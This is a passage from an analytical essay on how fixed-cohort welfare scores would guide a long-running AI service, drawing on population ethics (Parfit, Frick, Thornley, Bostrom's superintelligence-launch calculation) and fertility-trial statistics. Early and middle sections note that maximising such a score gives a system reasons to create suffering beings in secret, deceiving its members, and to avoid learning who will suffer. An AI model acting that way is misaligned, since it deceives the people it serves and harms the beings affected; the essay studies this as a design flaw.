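When a system uses later beings, S therefore counts the electricity and materials needed to run them, if members could have used those resources, but not their pain. It also gives no reason to help them once they exist. If relieving all ten took a hundredth of a unit from one member, the score would be higher without the relief. Maximising S doesn't favour cruelty for its own sake, and if helping later beings had no effect on members, the score would be the same either way.

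The members' compassion offers some protection. If each member would lose 0.2 from distress at knowing about the beings, creating them openly would lower S by 0.1 overall. But the system could still raise S by 0.1 by creating them in secret, so the members' compassion gives it a reason to deceive them.

The later beings need not be human. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines a company called OpenMind that creates Emma, an AI system capable of being harmed, and trains her to behave as people want. The paper lists several ways in which this differs from parents having a child they will love:

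- OpenMind creates Emma for her usefulness and can foresee that training will harm her, mostly for the benefit of others.
- Her training involves many millennia of cognitive processing, so the harm is far greater than the harm in a typical human life.
- The company may have to create and destroy many versions of Emma to get one that behaves as intended.

If the cohort consists of humans, none of this affects S. The score would reflect what Emma does for the members and any danger she poses to them. It is uncertain whether present AI systems can suffer, but S would be the same even if they certainly could.

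### When most people would permit cruelty

Leaving artificial people out is also a danger in coherent extrapolated volition, where a selfish majority might permit the torture of artificial beings. Arbital describes a version in which 90% of people would enjoy such power so much that their wishes would outweigh even strong opposition from the other 10%.

Arbital asks whether members of that minority would still have a reason to let the system follow everyone's wishes if they were the ones building it. Being fair to the other 90% would be unfair to the artificial people. Ignoring the 90% would not betray any supporters, because in this scenario the 90% never supported the project. The builders also could not claim to be deferring to a wiser judgment, because they would not regard the result as wise. As a safeguard, Arbital proposes the check described earlier, which lets the project's contributors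 reject the outcome.

Coherent extrapolated volition leads to this result only if most people would want it, or at least tolerate it, after reflection. S can lead to it even if every member of the cohort is kind, because S measures how members' lives go, not what they would approve of. Arbital's scenario also requires people to be extremely selfish, whereas even a slight improvement in members' comfort raises S, however many beings are tortured to achieve it.

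### A thousand years and no children

Giving no weight to creating happy lives seems harmless when one couple decides not to have a child, but it is harder to accept when the choice affects all future generations. In Parfit's example, people live for a thousand years but have no children, so human history ends with them.

Parfit considers two groups who would deny that this is bad. Pessimists think most lives contain so much suffering that it is wrong to inflict life on anyone. Parfit says this view was fairly plausible in earlier centuries, but believes our successors could prevent most suffering. Optimists think most lives are worth living, but some accept the narrow person-affecting principle and a similar principle that an act cannot be wrong if it is worse for nobody.

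If the cohort is everyone alive today, S matches the optimists' view but requires much less than a thousand years of life. It would rank the end of humanity above its survival if each member gained one pleasant afternoon, however many good lives would otherwise have followed. Parfit's people also choose their long lives, but S doesn't require consent. A system could sterilise everyone against their will and still raise the score, provided the extra years were worth more to them than the children they had wanted.

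People who accept the procreative asymmetry do not have to welcome this outcome. Frick argues that they can still care morally about humanity's long-term survival, because humanity has *final value*, meaning value for its own sake. On that view, there can be a reason to keep humanity going even if there is no reason to create someone just because they would be happy. S has no term for this kind of value either.

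### Bostrom's calculation for people alive today

Bostrom's 2026 paper on when to launch superintelligence also takes the standpoint of existing people. In its simplest calculation, people have 40 years left to live without superintelligence and 1,400 if it is launched and doesn't kill them, so launching is worth a risk of killing everyone of up to 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97.1%.

Bostrom gets roughly 40 remaining years from a worldwide life expectancy at birth of about 73 and a median age of a little over 30. He gets 1,400 years by assuming that everybody would have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old today, about 0.07% a year, for as long as they lived.

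The result depends heavily on the assumed 1,400 years of life. In Bostrom's figures, if superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97.1% to 33.3%. Making life after the launch twice as good as life now then raises it to 66.7%. With 1,400 years, doubling the quality of life raises it only from 97.1% to 98.6%.

A second model lets people delay the launch while safety research reduces the risk. Waiting has a cost, because existing people go on dying at a rate of about one in 40 each year. Bostrom's formula for the best launch date implies that people should launch once the risk has fallen to

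(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (0.025), m₁ is the rate afterwards (about 0.0007), and r is the rate at which the risk declines. If the risk falls by 10% a year, r is about 0.105 and the launch should come when the risk reaches 19%. Starting from 50%, that takes 9.4 years. If the risk falls by only 1% a year, people should launch at 69%, because too many of them would die while waiting for it to fall further. (One of the published waiting times is wrong. For a risk that starts at 95% and falls by 1% a year, Bostrom gives 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.)

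In the model, launching at such high risks scores better than waiting partly because the score counts the deaths that occur during a delay but not the births. If newborns counted equally, a delay would lower the score much less, since new people would be there to benefit from a later launch. Extinction would lower it much more, as in the earlier calculation where counting future generations cut the acceptable risk to less than two in a million.

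Bostrom also notes that the risk figure could represent the share of humanity the launch is expected to kill. A 97% chance of killing everyone then scores the same as killing 97% of people for certain, because both give existing people an average of 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years. But killing 97% of eight billion people would leave 240 million survivors who could have descendants, whereas the gamble would probably leave nobody. S doesn't reflect this difference because it doesn't count beings who come later.

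### Bostrom's caveats and the replies

Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. It leaves out digital minds with moral status, along with other subjects he calls "arcane", so it does not cover a being like Emma. Bostrom also considers people's concern for their relatives and concludes that its effects may roughly cancel out. Grandparents might favour a delay for the sake of their grandchildren, who can safely wait longer, while younger people might favour an earlier launch for the sake of their parents.

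In the discussion below the online version, Bostrom adds that he would not argue that the person-affecting stance is correct, or endorse it all things considered. He thinks it may be part of a more plausible view, or one group in a "moral parliament", where different moral theories each have some influence.

Haggstrom calls the paper's stated restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the recommendations. He argues that Bostrom is still responsible for publishing this analysis first and leaving future generations for later. Haggstrom also doubts that the calculation reflects what existing people want, because it counts only their welfare and leaves out preferences such as his own concern for future generations. He expects most people to refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in exchange for a chance of living to 1,000. He thinks a launch should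 require informed consent from at least a solid majority of the world's population.

One commenter on Bostrom's paper says existing people want their children to have happy lives and want the world not to end, which a count of healthy years doesn't capture. Another objects that the calculation leaves out futures worse than death, such as permanent servitude to whoever controls the AI. A third defends person-affecting views against the charge of selfishness, arguing that it isn't obvious that creating new happy people is the altruistic thing to do while there is suffering in the world.

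These replies show that what is good for existing people can differ from what they want. A fixed-cohort score could reflect members' concern for future generations if it measured their informed wishes, as Hibbard's formula does. S measures well-being, so their concern counts only if it affects how their own lives go.

### Complaints and the twins case

Person-affecting views offer a natural defence of the procreative asymmetry, based on who could complain. If a couple decide against having a happy child, nobody is worse off. Thornley, who rejects person-affecting views, grants that from this angle the decision looks like a victimless crime, and so perhaps no crime at all. But if the couple have a miserable child, that child has every reason to complain.

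Narveson agrees that we should not create miserable beings. But the Center for Reducing Suffering points out a difficulty with explaining this by saying that existence is bad for the child. If existence can be bad for one person, it seems it can also be good for another. A defender of the asymmetry then has to explain why the harm gives us a reason not to create a miserable child, while the benefit gives us no reason to create a happy one.

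One option is simply to count complaints and give no weight to the good in new lives. Thornley shows what can go wrong, using a case that two other philosophers, Christopher Meacham and Joe Horton, had raised in similar forms. There are three options:

| Option | Amy | Bobby | Who could have been better off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create neither | – | – | nobody |
| Favour Bobby | 99 | 100 | Amy, by 1 |
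| Favour Amy | 100 | 99 | Bobby, by 1 |

If a person has a complaint whenever another option would have been better for them, both ways of creating Amy and Bobby produce a complaint, while creating neither child produces none. If the children's excellent lives carry no weight against that complaint, it is wrong to create them under this theory, even though each would have a welfare of 99 or more.

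Thornley notes that anyone in the early stages of a twin pregnancy is in much the same position. Parents have to divide their time, money and attention, and almost any division will affect how well each twin does. Splitting everything equally does not help, because each twin could have done better with a larger share.

The asymmetry implies only that there is no reason to create Amy and Bobby, and it allows parents to have them, so the twins case does not refute it. The problem comes from measuring complaints against the best life a person could have had. If a person can complain about being created only when their life is below 0, the twins have no complaint and the beings at −9 still do.

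### Frick's comparison with promises

Frick offers a fuller explanation, arguing that well-being matters because people matter, and that total utilitarians reverse this when they value people for the well-being they add to the world. On this view, an unhappy person's moral status gives us a reason to care, but if someone never exists, nobody misses out on happiness, so there is nothing to regret on their behalf.

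Frick compares creating people with making promises. If I know that I can't keep a promise, I have a reason not to make it, but being able to keep it doesn't give me a reason to make it. The same pattern holds outside morality. Lacking a working oxygen mask is a reason not to climb Everest, but having one is not a reason to climb it.

The principle Frick proposes for procreation is conditional, and everything depends on where the condition goes:

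- **Wide scope.** I have a reason to do the following: if I create a person, ensure that their life is worth living.
- **Narrow scope.** If I create a person, I then have a reason to ensure that their life is worth living.

I can comply with the wide-scope principle either by creating someone with a good life or by creating nobody. If the person's life would be miserable whatever I did, I can comply only by not creating them. If their life would be happy, I comply whether or not I create them. The principle therefore yields both parts of the asymmetry.

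The narrow-scope principle gives no reason against creating a miserable person, because its reason to help applies only once the person exists. A renewed cohort has the same problem if the system is guided only by the current period's score. The score gives the system a reason to help the ten beings at −9 once they have joined the list, but no reason not to create them.

Frick adds that a life can meet the standard to a greater or lesser degree. If I am going to create a particular child anyway, I have a reason to give that child a very happy life instead of a moderately happy one. This reason applies only to choosing between ways of creating the same child, and isn't a reason against creating the child. Amy's missing unit of well-being is therefore a reason to favour her if the twins are going to exist, but it isn't a reason to create neither twin.

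Frick does not present this argument as conclusive, and a total utilitarian can reject its starting point. *Against Conditional Beneficence* says Frick's defence of the asymmetry is widely regarded as the best, but finds three conceptual errors in it. One concerns "state-regarding reasons", Frick's name for the reasons total utilitarians recognise. The essay argues that Frick introduces these as reasons to bring valuable things into existence, but later uses the term to draw a different distinction. If so, showing that people are not mere containers for well-being may not establish that their possible happiness gives no reason to create them. Bykvist and Campbell (2025), in *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, consider Frick's account more plausible than earlier ones.

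The Center for Reducing Suffering finds the explanation coherent but "oddly indirect", and suggests a simpler one, that reducing suffering is more important than promoting happiness. On that view, we should avoid creating miserable beings because they would suffer, and we don't have to work out what reasons depend on their existence.

### Can the score add only later suffering?

That suggestion points to an easy repair. A designer could keep the cohort as it is and add the levels of any later beings who are below 0, while ignoring later beings at 0 or above. If M(x) is the sum of those negative levels in outcome x, the new score is

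R(x) = n × S(x) + M(x)

With ten members at an average of 5.2, doing nothing scores 52. Creating ten beings at level 9 also scores 52, and so does creating Amy and Bobby. Creating the ten beings at level −9 scores 53 − 90, or −37. R therefore matches both claims in the procreative asymmetry and permits creating the twins.

It still allows the service to exploit later beings until their lives are only just worth living. Suppose ten beings will exist whatever happens, and the service can leave them at level 9 or work them so hard that they fall to 0. If the extra work lifts each member by 0.1, R rises from 52 to 53. Frick's account objects to this, because it gives us a reason to make the same people's lives better even when they are already worth living. (R is just as indifferent if the beings at 0 would be different people from those at 9, which is the non-identity problem.)

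Another difficulty is that the happiness of other new beings can't make up for one miserable life. If a million beings were created, 999,999 at level 9 and one at −9, R would fall by 9, so by this score it would be better to create none of them. Creating a single child with a one-in-a-million chance of a miserable life also lowers R slightly, because the far greater chance of happiness adds nothing. Every child faces some such risk, so every birth lowers R unless cohort members gain enough from it.

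The usual statement of the asymmetry covers only lives that we can foresee will be happy or miserable, so it does not settle how to treat such risks. In *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, Thomas (2019) proposes general principles for working out what to do in risky choices that affect many people, starting from risk-free choices that affect one person. The principles fit several complete theories of the asymmetry, which differ on substantive questions. In "hard" versions, creating good lives can never justify harming people who would exist anyway. S and R are both hard in this sense, since later happiness adds nothing to either score.

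A designer could soften R by counting a new being's expected level only if it is below 0. A child with a 99% chance of living at 9 and a 1% chance of living at −9 has an expected level of 8.82, so creating the child would be neutral. But the score would then depend on what information the system has, which would give the system a reason not to find out who will suffer. Suppose it can create the million beings only as a batch. If it has identified the one who will live at −9, creating the batch lowers the score by 9. If it has established only that one of them will, each being's expected level is almost 9 and creating the batch does not lower the score.

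R has its worst results over the long term. Suppose again that humanity's survival leads to 10¹⁷ future lives, and that one in a million is miserable, at a level of −1, while the rest are happy. The miserable lives total −100 billion. If the eight billion people alive today average 5.2, their well-being totals 41.6 billion. R would therefore rank painlessly killing everyone alive today above humanity's survival. S would never do this, because it leaves out future lives and counts the loss to the people killed.

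This comes close to what *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (2025) calls antinatalism, the view that extinction is better than survival even if all the additional people would be happy and would make nobody else worse off. The difference is that R ranks the two equally if every future life is happy. But a future without a single miserable life is much less likely than one in which our successors prevent most suffering, as Parfit hoped they could.

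Someone who gives suffering priority over everything else might accept these results, and the Center for Reducing Suffering points out that every moral view has some counterintuitive implications. But the results are serious drawbacks for a designer who only wanted to stop a service from benefiting by creating miserable beings. To avoid them, the designer would have to give some weight to later happiness too, which could again reward the service for adding people.

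## What does the score say when a choice changes who will be born?

A policy that lasts for decades affects both who is born and how well they live. This makes it hard to explain what is wrong with a choice that leads to a worse future, because the people living in that future would not otherwise have existed. Philosophers call this the *non-identity problem*. Fixed-cohort scoring gives bad answers in these cases, but it would give many of the same answers even if policies did not affect who was born.

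### Parfit's depletion case

Every person grew from a particular egg and sperm. Parfit argues that if your parents had conceived a child a month earlier or later than they did, they would have had somebody else. Most policies affect when people conceive, so they change who is born. Parfit asks how many of us could truly say that we would have been born even if nobody had invented railways and cars.

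In Parfit's example, a community must choose between conserving certain resources (Conservation) and using them up (Depletion). Under Depletion, people live slightly better for about two centuries. For many centuries after that, the quality of life is much lower than it would have been under Conservation, because people have to find substitutes for the depleted resources. These later people's lives are still worth living, and none of them would have existed under Conservation.

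Depletion therefore seems bad for nobody. People alive today gain from it, and the people of later centuries would never have lived without it. By the same logic, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem*, an environmentally responsible choice very probably makes no particular future person better off. It brings different, better-off people into existence instead. Parfit concludes that a choice can have bad effects without being worse for anyone.

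Suppose the ten cohort members average 5.2 under Conservation and 5.3 under Depletion. A thousand people live later, at level 8 under Conservation and level 3 under Depletion. S ranks Depletion higher, by 5.3 to 5.2, and would do so even if a billion people lived later. The total view ranks Conservation higher, by 8,052 to 3,053. R also counts later suffering, but it gives the same ranking as S here because lives at level 3 are above zero.

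Parfit doubts that rights can solve the whole problem, so keeping S and adding a separate rule to protect the rights of future people may not be enough. A man whose mother was 14 when he was born wrote to *The Times* to complain about a politician who had welcomed a fall in teenage pregnancies. His early years had been hard, but he was glad to be alive. Parfit says that the man could waive any right he had to a better start in life, but that it would still have been better if his mother had waited and had a different child. Parfit also describes a milder version of Depletion, in which the people of later centuries are much better off than we are. They can hardly have a right to live even better, but the choice lowers the quality of life in the future far more than it raises ours.

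### If the same people would live later anyway

To remove the non-identity problem, Parfit suggests imagining that human reproduction worked differently, so that the same thousand people would live later under either policy. Depletion would then lower each of them from 8 to 3, which is an ordinary harm to particular people. Depletion would still score higher on S, because S excludes these people, as it excludes the child in Parfit's broken-glass example.

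If the same thousand people would be born under either policy, a necessitarian list would count them. The average over all 1,010 people would then be about 8.0 under Conservation and 3.0 under Depletion. But if the policies change who is born, the list leaves out the thousand, and Depletion again scores higher.

| Who counts | Same people live later | Different people live later |
|---|---|---|
| The ten members only | Depletion | Depletion |
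| Everyone who will exist under either policy | Conservation | Depletion |
| Everyone who ever lives | Conservation | Conservation |

S therefore fails in two ways. It leaves out later people whom the choice straightforwardly harms, though a longer list could include them. It also provides no way to compare people who would exist under only one policy, and no list of particular people who will exist whichever policy is chosen can fix that.

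Another of Parfit's examples separates these failures within a single decision. Two rare conditions in women cause the same disability in their children, who still have lives worth living. Doctors can treat one during pregnancy but not the other, which goes away if the woman waits two months before conceiving. A government can afford to test for only one condition, and either programme would mean 1,000 fewer children a year with the disability. Testing during pregnancy lets doctors prevent the disability in children who would exist anyway, whereas testing before conception leads couples to wait and have different children.

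Parfit judges the programmes equally worthwhile, and would prefer testing before conception if it achieved results in a few more cases. He holds the *No-Difference View*, on which it makes no moral difference whether a bad effect is worse for particular people. As Parfit later acknowledged, many people instead hold a *two-tier view*, on which a bad effect that is worse for no one still matters, but less than one that is worse for someone. Under a necessitarian list, pregnancy testing would rank higher even if testing before conception prevented ten times as many cases. S treats the programmes alike only because it excludes what either does for the children. If the parents are in the cohort, S includes how they fare. Otherwise, it is highest for whichever option burdens members least, even if that means cancelling both programmes.

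### Amy, Bobby and a third option

Thornley reduces the problem to two possible people. In *One-Shot Non-Identity*, we must create either Amy, whose life would be barely good at level 1, or Bobby, whose life would be wonderful at level 100. *Expanded Non-Identity* adds the option of creating both of them at level 10. If none of this affects the cohort, the scores are:

| Option | Amy | Bobby | Total for Amy and Bobby | Fixed-cohort score |
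|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amy alone | 1 | – | 1 | 5.2 |
| Bobby alone | – | 100 | 100 | 5.2 |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 20 | 5.2 |

S is the same whether we create Amy or Bobby. If we can also create both, S is the same for all three options. We may then choose any of the three, if we may choose any option with the highest score.

Thornley calls a person-affecting view *narrow* if it permits creating Amy instead of Bobby in the One-Shot case. Such a view must permit at least one option in the Expanded case, and Thornley argues that each possibility has an implausible result:

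- **Permitting Amy alone** means permitting a *dominated* option. Creating both would be better for Amy, would give Bobby a good life and would leave the two equal.
- **Permitting both** means permitting us to lower Bobby from 100 to 10 in order to create a mediocre life for Amy. Even total utilitarianism forbids this, because it reduces the total from 100 to 20.
- **Permitting only Bobby alone** means that a wrong option can change what else is permitted. Creating Amy alone was permissible until it became possible to create both, although creating both is itself wrong.

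Thornley compares the last result to a story about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered apple pie instead of blueberry, then switched to blueberry when the waiter said there was also cherry.

Fixed-cohort scoring avoids Morgenbesser's pattern. Each option's score depends only on what happens under that option, so adding a new option cannot change the scores of the old ones. If the new option is wrong, some old option scores higher. Any option that scores lower than the new one therefore already scored lower than that old option. The same argument works for any rule that gives each outcome a fixed number and permits whatever scores highest.

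But S has both of the other implausible results, and in a worse form than a narrow view needs to accept. A defender of narrow views might say that creating Amy alone is permissible only because creating both would harm Bobby, who could have had 100. Thornley answers that this is a reason to create Bobby alone, not Amy alone. Even if the defence worked, it would not help S. If the only options were Amy alone at 1 and both at 10, Bobby could not have 100, and S would still tie them. S would also tie Bobby alone at 100 with both at 10 if those were the only options, though Thornley thinks creating both would certainly be wrong.

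As in earlier cases, even the smallest gain to a member would break these ties. If creating only Amy spared one member some trouble, a system maximising S would have to choose that option.

### Defences of choosing the worse-off child

Several philosophers accept that it is permissible to create the person with the worse life. But their arguments are mostly about what people are obliged to do, and S needs support for the stronger claim that the outcome with Amy is no worse.

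*The Intractability of the Nonidentity Problem* (Heyd) argues that an act that harms no one cannot be wrong, and that an act does not harm people who owe their existence to it. A user of S could use this argument to justify creating Amy. They could not use it to justify Depletion if the same people would live later anyway, because those people would not owe their existence to the policy. Heyd extends the argument to "biographical identity", so that adults do nothing wrong by raising a child with one such identity when another would have been more advantageous. If the child is in the cohort, S differs from Heyd's view because it gives the better upbringing a higher score.

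In *Solving the Non-Identity Problem*, Boonin (2019) discusses an imagined woman, Wilma, who could have a sighted child, Rocks, if she took a pill every day for two months before conceiving. She instead conceives at once and has a blind child, Pebbles, whose life is worth living. Boonin argues that Wilma does nothing wrong, because she does not make Pebbles worse off than Pebbles would otherwise have been.

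In a passage that Parfit quotes, Boonin calls Wilma's choice "far worse from the point of view of overall human well-being". He compares it to keeping a small sum of money that would have saved a distant child's life, which many people regard as worse but not wrong. This comparison does not apply to S, because S does not rank Wilma's choice as worse. If she is in the cohort and skipping the pills makes her a tenth of a unit better off, S ranks her choice as better.

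Parfit replies that an act is wrong if it makes things go much worse and some alternative would be worse for nobody, violate no rights and have no other moral flaw. If the alternative would impose a heavy burden on Wilma, that raises a further question about how much morality can demand of her, but it does not show that harmless acts are always permissible. Boonin is more troubled by a larger case in which a wealthy society adopts an energy policy that slightly raises its standard of living but kills tens of thousands of people five centuries later. Those people would not have existed under a safer policy. *The morality of creating lives not worth living* also notes that Boonin's solution seems to have implications even more implausible than the verdict on Wilma.

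Mogensen describes a similar case in *Staking Our Future*. Hiroko can conceive a blind child now or a sighted child in a year. Mogensen suggests that waiting would be better but isn't obligatory. Hiroko is allowed to have a blind child if the alternative is no child, and to have no child if the alternative is a sighted one. Anyone who says she must not choose the blind child over the sighted one therefore has to explain why.

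Mogensen offers this only as a way of shifting the burden of proof, because permissions do not always carry over from one pair of options to another. You may risk your life to save someone instead of keeping a lunch appointment, and you may play video games instead of risking your life, but you may not break the appointment to play video games. Mogensen argues that nobody has satisfactorily explained why permissions would fail to carry over in Hiroko's case. Demandingness does not explain it, for example, since we can suppose that Hiroko would be equally happy with or without a child.

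This argument does not support S, which gives the same score whichever of the two children is born if the cohort is unaffected. Mogensen calls the view that waiting would not even be better "extremely counter-intuitive".

In *Why Wear Blinders?*, Roberts (2019) accepts the verdict on Wilma but limits it to cases with only two options. In one of Roberts's cases, Warren is about to create a child, Percy, by in vitro fertilisation. For $100, Warren adds a chemical to the dish that will impair the child. If he had not done so, he would have thrown the contents away, so Percy is no worse off than he would otherwise have been. But Warren could also have left the dish alone, and Percy would have been born unimpaired. Roberts argues that harm depends on what Warren could have done for Percy, even if he would never have done it.

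Boonin agrees that Warren acts wrongly, but explains why by splitting the choice in two. Warren first decides not to leave the dish alone, and then chooses between adding the chemical and throwing the contents away. The first decision wrongs Percy because of what Warren goes on to do. Both philosophers condemn an act that would raise S if Warren is in the cohort and Percy is not, because S then includes the benefit of the $100 but not the impairment.

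Roberts also denies that the verdict on Wilma extends to policies such as Depletion. There are many ways of carrying out a safe policy, and some of them could lead to the birth of the same person who would have suffered under the risky one. That is extremely unlikely, but Roberts points out that the person's chance of existing under the risky policy was also almost zero before anyone chose. If a possible person has the same tiny chance of being born under Conservation and Depletion, Conservation offers them the better prospect, a life at 8 instead of 3. S gives that prospect no weight, so Roberts's defence of the narrow verdict is also an argument against using a fixed cohort in the cases where a long-lived system would do the most damage.

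### Views that favour Bobby

A *wide person-affecting view* says that if we are going to create either Amy or Bobby, it should be Bobby, but we may create nobody if that is an option. Parfit came to think a principle of this kind was the best solution to the non-identity problem. The principle relies on the idea that causing someone to have a good life benefits that person, even though never existing would not have been worse for them. Parfit calls this an *existential benefit*.

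An objector may say that a benefit must leave someone better off than they would have been. Parfit replies that some things are good in themselves. We can judge a sports team only by how it does against others, but a friendship is good for someone whatever we compare it with, and so is a happy life. One outcome is then in one way worse than another if it benefits people less, whoever those people are. Creating Amy gives her a benefit of 1, whereas creating Bobby would have given him 100. Likewise, Depletion benefits the people of later centuries much less than Conservation would have benefited the different people who would have lived instead. (Adler's theory also favours Bobby, by comparing each life with never existing.)

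This principle also implies that creating Bobby is better in one way than creating nobody. A wide view remains a person-affecting view in Thornley's sense only if it adds that we may decline to give such benefits.

Caspar Hare reaches the same verdict by a different argument, which Boonin describes and criticises. Hare imagines Tess, whose job is to make car accidents less harmful. Her new rules change which drivers crash, so Jill suffers a minor injury instead of Jack suffering a serious one. The rules are worse for Jill but better for "the accident victim", whoever that turns out to be. Hare argues that Wilma, similarly, ought to do what is better for "her child", whoever that turns out to be.

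Boonin objects that a doctor opening a practice could use the same reasoning to choose healthy patients, because that would be better for "my patients". Fixed cohorts are meant to remove this incentive to select patients. Boonin thinks Tess's duty comes from having agreed to take the job and is only a duty to minimise harm. Neither child is harmed by being conceived, so a duty like hers would not require Wilma to wait.

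Frick's explanation is that when we choose which of two people to create, we have a reason to create the one for whom we can better meet the standard that their life should go well. *Couldn't Be Happier* (2025) raises a worry about the basic intuition behind all these views, that we have moral reason to create someone with a great life instead of someone else with a good one.

### Creating Amy now and deciding about Bobby later

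Thornley's objection to wide views uses a case called *Two-Shot Non-Identity*. We first decide whether to create Amy at level 1. Once that decision is final, we decide whether to create Bobby at level 100. Wide views permit either choice in each decision when it arises alone. But creating Amy and then declining to create Bobby has the same result for both of them as choosing Amy in the One-Shot case, which wide views forbid.

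Thornley imagines two levers. Pulling the left one creates Amy, and pulling the right one prevents Bobby's existence. On a wide view that permits doing these in sequence, we may pull the left lever and then the right if we can pull them separately. If somebody ties the levers together, we can only pull both or neither, which is the One-Shot choice, and pulling both becomes wrong. Thornley finds it implausible that tying the levers together could make this difference.

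One could reply that the rope matters because it removes the options of creating both people and creating neither. Thornley answers with four buttons, for Amy alone, Bobby alone, both and neither. Since all the options are now available at once, the reply implies that we may press the button for Amy alone even though we could have pressed the one for Bobby alone, an implication that supporters of wide views don't want.

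A wide view could instead forbid creating Amy and then declining to create Bobby. What someone may do now would then depend on what they did long ago. To advise a friend on whether to have a child, you would need to know about every child they had already had or declined to have. Your friend would be required to have the new child if they had once had a child with a worse life than the new one would have, and forbidden to if they had once declined to have a child who would have been happier than this one, however wonderful the new child's life would be.

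On a compromise view, the sequence is wrong only if the parent foresaw the later choice or already intended to decline it. Thornley doubts that intentions can determine whether an act is permissible, and the friend's case is still awkward even if the friend foresaw everything.

Defenders can reply that past choices matter elsewhere in ethics, and that it often makes sense to adopt a plan and stick to it. Thornley accepts that this may be true in other cases, but asks for whose sake we would have to create Bobby. It cannot be for Amy's sake, because her life is already settled. If it is for Bobby's sake, or for nobody's, the same reason applies whether or not Amy exists. Frick's principle does not help either, because by then we are no longer choosing which of two people to create. Thornley concludes that we should give up the neutrality behind person-affecting views and accept that, other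 things being equal, we must create people who would have good lives.

This objection is weaker against someone who evaluates complete plans. They can reject the plan "create Amy, then decline Bobby" from the start, because "decline Amy, then create Bobby" is also available. Tying the levers together doesn't change that comparison. The difficulty returns if they have already created Amy, by mistake or because nobody knew Bobby would later be possible, and must decide what to do next.

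This difficulty doesn't arise for S, because S gives the same score to every sequence that leaves the cohort unaffected. It doesn't arise for the total view either, since that view favours creating Bobby whatever happened before. A score built on a wide view would have to evaluate whole plans or use a record of past choices. For a service that runs for decades, that record would have to include people the service could have created but never did.

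## How do medical trials score children conceived after enrolment?

In a fertility trial, researchers enrol a fixed group of women or couples and randomly assign each to a treatment. They also want to know how the treatment affects the resulting children, none of whom exists when enrolment closes. Researchers can compare treatments fairly by counting outcomes per woman enrolled, but they learn little about the children's health that way. Counting outcomes per live birth gives them that information but makes the comparison unfair.

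### Per woman and per birth

A per-woman figure is as fair as an intention-to-treat analysis because its denominator is everyone assigned to a treatment, pregnant or not. The denominator of a per-birth figure includes only the women who had a baby, and the treatment affects which women do.

Suppose two treatments are each given to 100 women, 50 in good health and 50 in poor health. Neither treatment affects any baby's health, but complications follow 20% of births to the healthier women and 60% of births to the others. Under treatment A, 20 of the healthier women and 5 of the others have a baby. Under treatment B, 20 women from each group do. Complications then follow 7 of 25 births under A (28%) and 16 of 40 under B (40%). B looks harmful to babies, but its complication rate is higher only because it helped more women in poor health to have a baby.

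The same mistake can make a worse treatment look faster. Wilkinson and Stocking give an example in which one of six patients has a baby under treatment A and four of six do under treatment B. If A's only birth follows the first attempt, and B's follow the first, first, second and third, the average time to a birth is 1 attempt for A and 1.75 for B, because the average leaves out the patients who had no baby.

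Per-woman figures have a different weakness. A woman without a baby counts the same as a woman whose baby had no complications, so a treatment can lower the complication rate by preventing births. The score R had the same weakness because it added later suffering to S but not later happiness.

### Two drugs in the AMIGOS trial

Chiu, Stensrud and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Prenatal Treatments on Offspring Events*, show how much depends on the choice of measure. They used data from AMIGOS, a trial of three ovary-stimulating drugs in 900 couples with unexplained infertility who were having insemination, to compare two of the drugs, letrozole and gonadotropin. They counted a complication if a baby had jaundice or breathing difficulties, spent more than three days in hospital or was admitted to intensive care. Twins counted as one complication if either or both were ill, so even here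 the unit was the mother.

| | Letrozole | Gonadotropin |
|---|---|---|
| Women assigned | 299 | 301 |
| Had a live birth | 56 (19%) | 97 (32%) |
| Had a live birth without complications | 37 (12%) | 65 (22%) |
| Had a live birth with complications | 19 (6.4%) | 32 (11%) |
| Complications per live birth | 34% | 33% |

Chiu and colleagues define five effects, the first two of which need only the per-woman figures. One is the effect on a *composite event*, which occurs if a woman has no baby or a baby with complications, so a baby with jaundice counts as no better than no baby. The event occurred for 88% of women on letrozole and 78% on gonadotropin, a difference of 9.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15), so a couple who wanted to avoid both outcomes would choose gonadotropin.

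The *total effect* on complications counts only babies with complications. Letrozole lowers the risk by 4.3 points (0.0 to 8.9), so a couple who cared only about avoiding complications would choose it. A drug that prevented every birth would score even better on this measure. *Illustrating Implications of Misaligned Causal Questions and Statistics* describes the same problem in an old trial of oestrogen for prostate cancer, where oestrogen could appear to protect men from dying of the cancer because it caused some of them to die of heart disease first.

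The other three effects are meant to separate a drug's effect on babies' health from its effect on whether a baby is born. One is the *controlled direct effect*, the difference the drugs would make if every couple had a live birth. Chiu and colleagues estimate it at 0.8 points (−15 to 16), but nobody knows how to guarantee a birth, so the number is hard to interpret. The estimate also requires adjusting for everything that affects both the chance of a birth and the baby's health. The researchers had data on the women's age, ovarian reserve and medical history but did not adjust for semen quality or genetic factors.

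To estimate *separable effects*, researchers imagine each drug as two components, one affecting the chance of a birth and the other affecting the baby's health directly. Replacing gonadotropin's health component with letrozole's changes the risk of complications by 0.2 points (−2.8 to 3.4), while replacing its birth component lowers the risk by 4.5 points (2.1 to 7.4). If those estimates are right, letrozole led to fewer complications almost entirely because it led to fewer babies. But doctors cannot give the components separately, and Chiu and colleagues say that dividing these drugs this way may be hard to justify.

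### Women who would have a baby either way

The fifth effect applies only to women who would have a live birth on either drug. Let D be 1 if a woman has a live birth and Y be 1 if her baby has complications. The subscripts stand for the drug, 1 for letrozole and 0 for gonadotropin, so D₁ is whether she would have a birth on letrozole. The effect is

E(Y₁ − Y₀ | D₁ = D₀ = 1)

or the average difference in complications among women for whom D₁ and D₀ are both 1. In the example with treatments A and B, this effect is zero, as it should be, because neither treatment affects any baby's health.

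Statisticians use the same formula when patients may die before researchers can measure an outcome. *Truncation by death in the sufficient cause framework* (Gonçalves, Yamamoto and Suzuki, 2026) describes a trial that measures quality of life after a year. Patients who die have no quality of life to measure, so the researchers compare the treatments among *always-survivors*, who would live through the year with or without treatment. Here D is 1 for a patient who survives, and the formula gives the *survivor average causal effect*.

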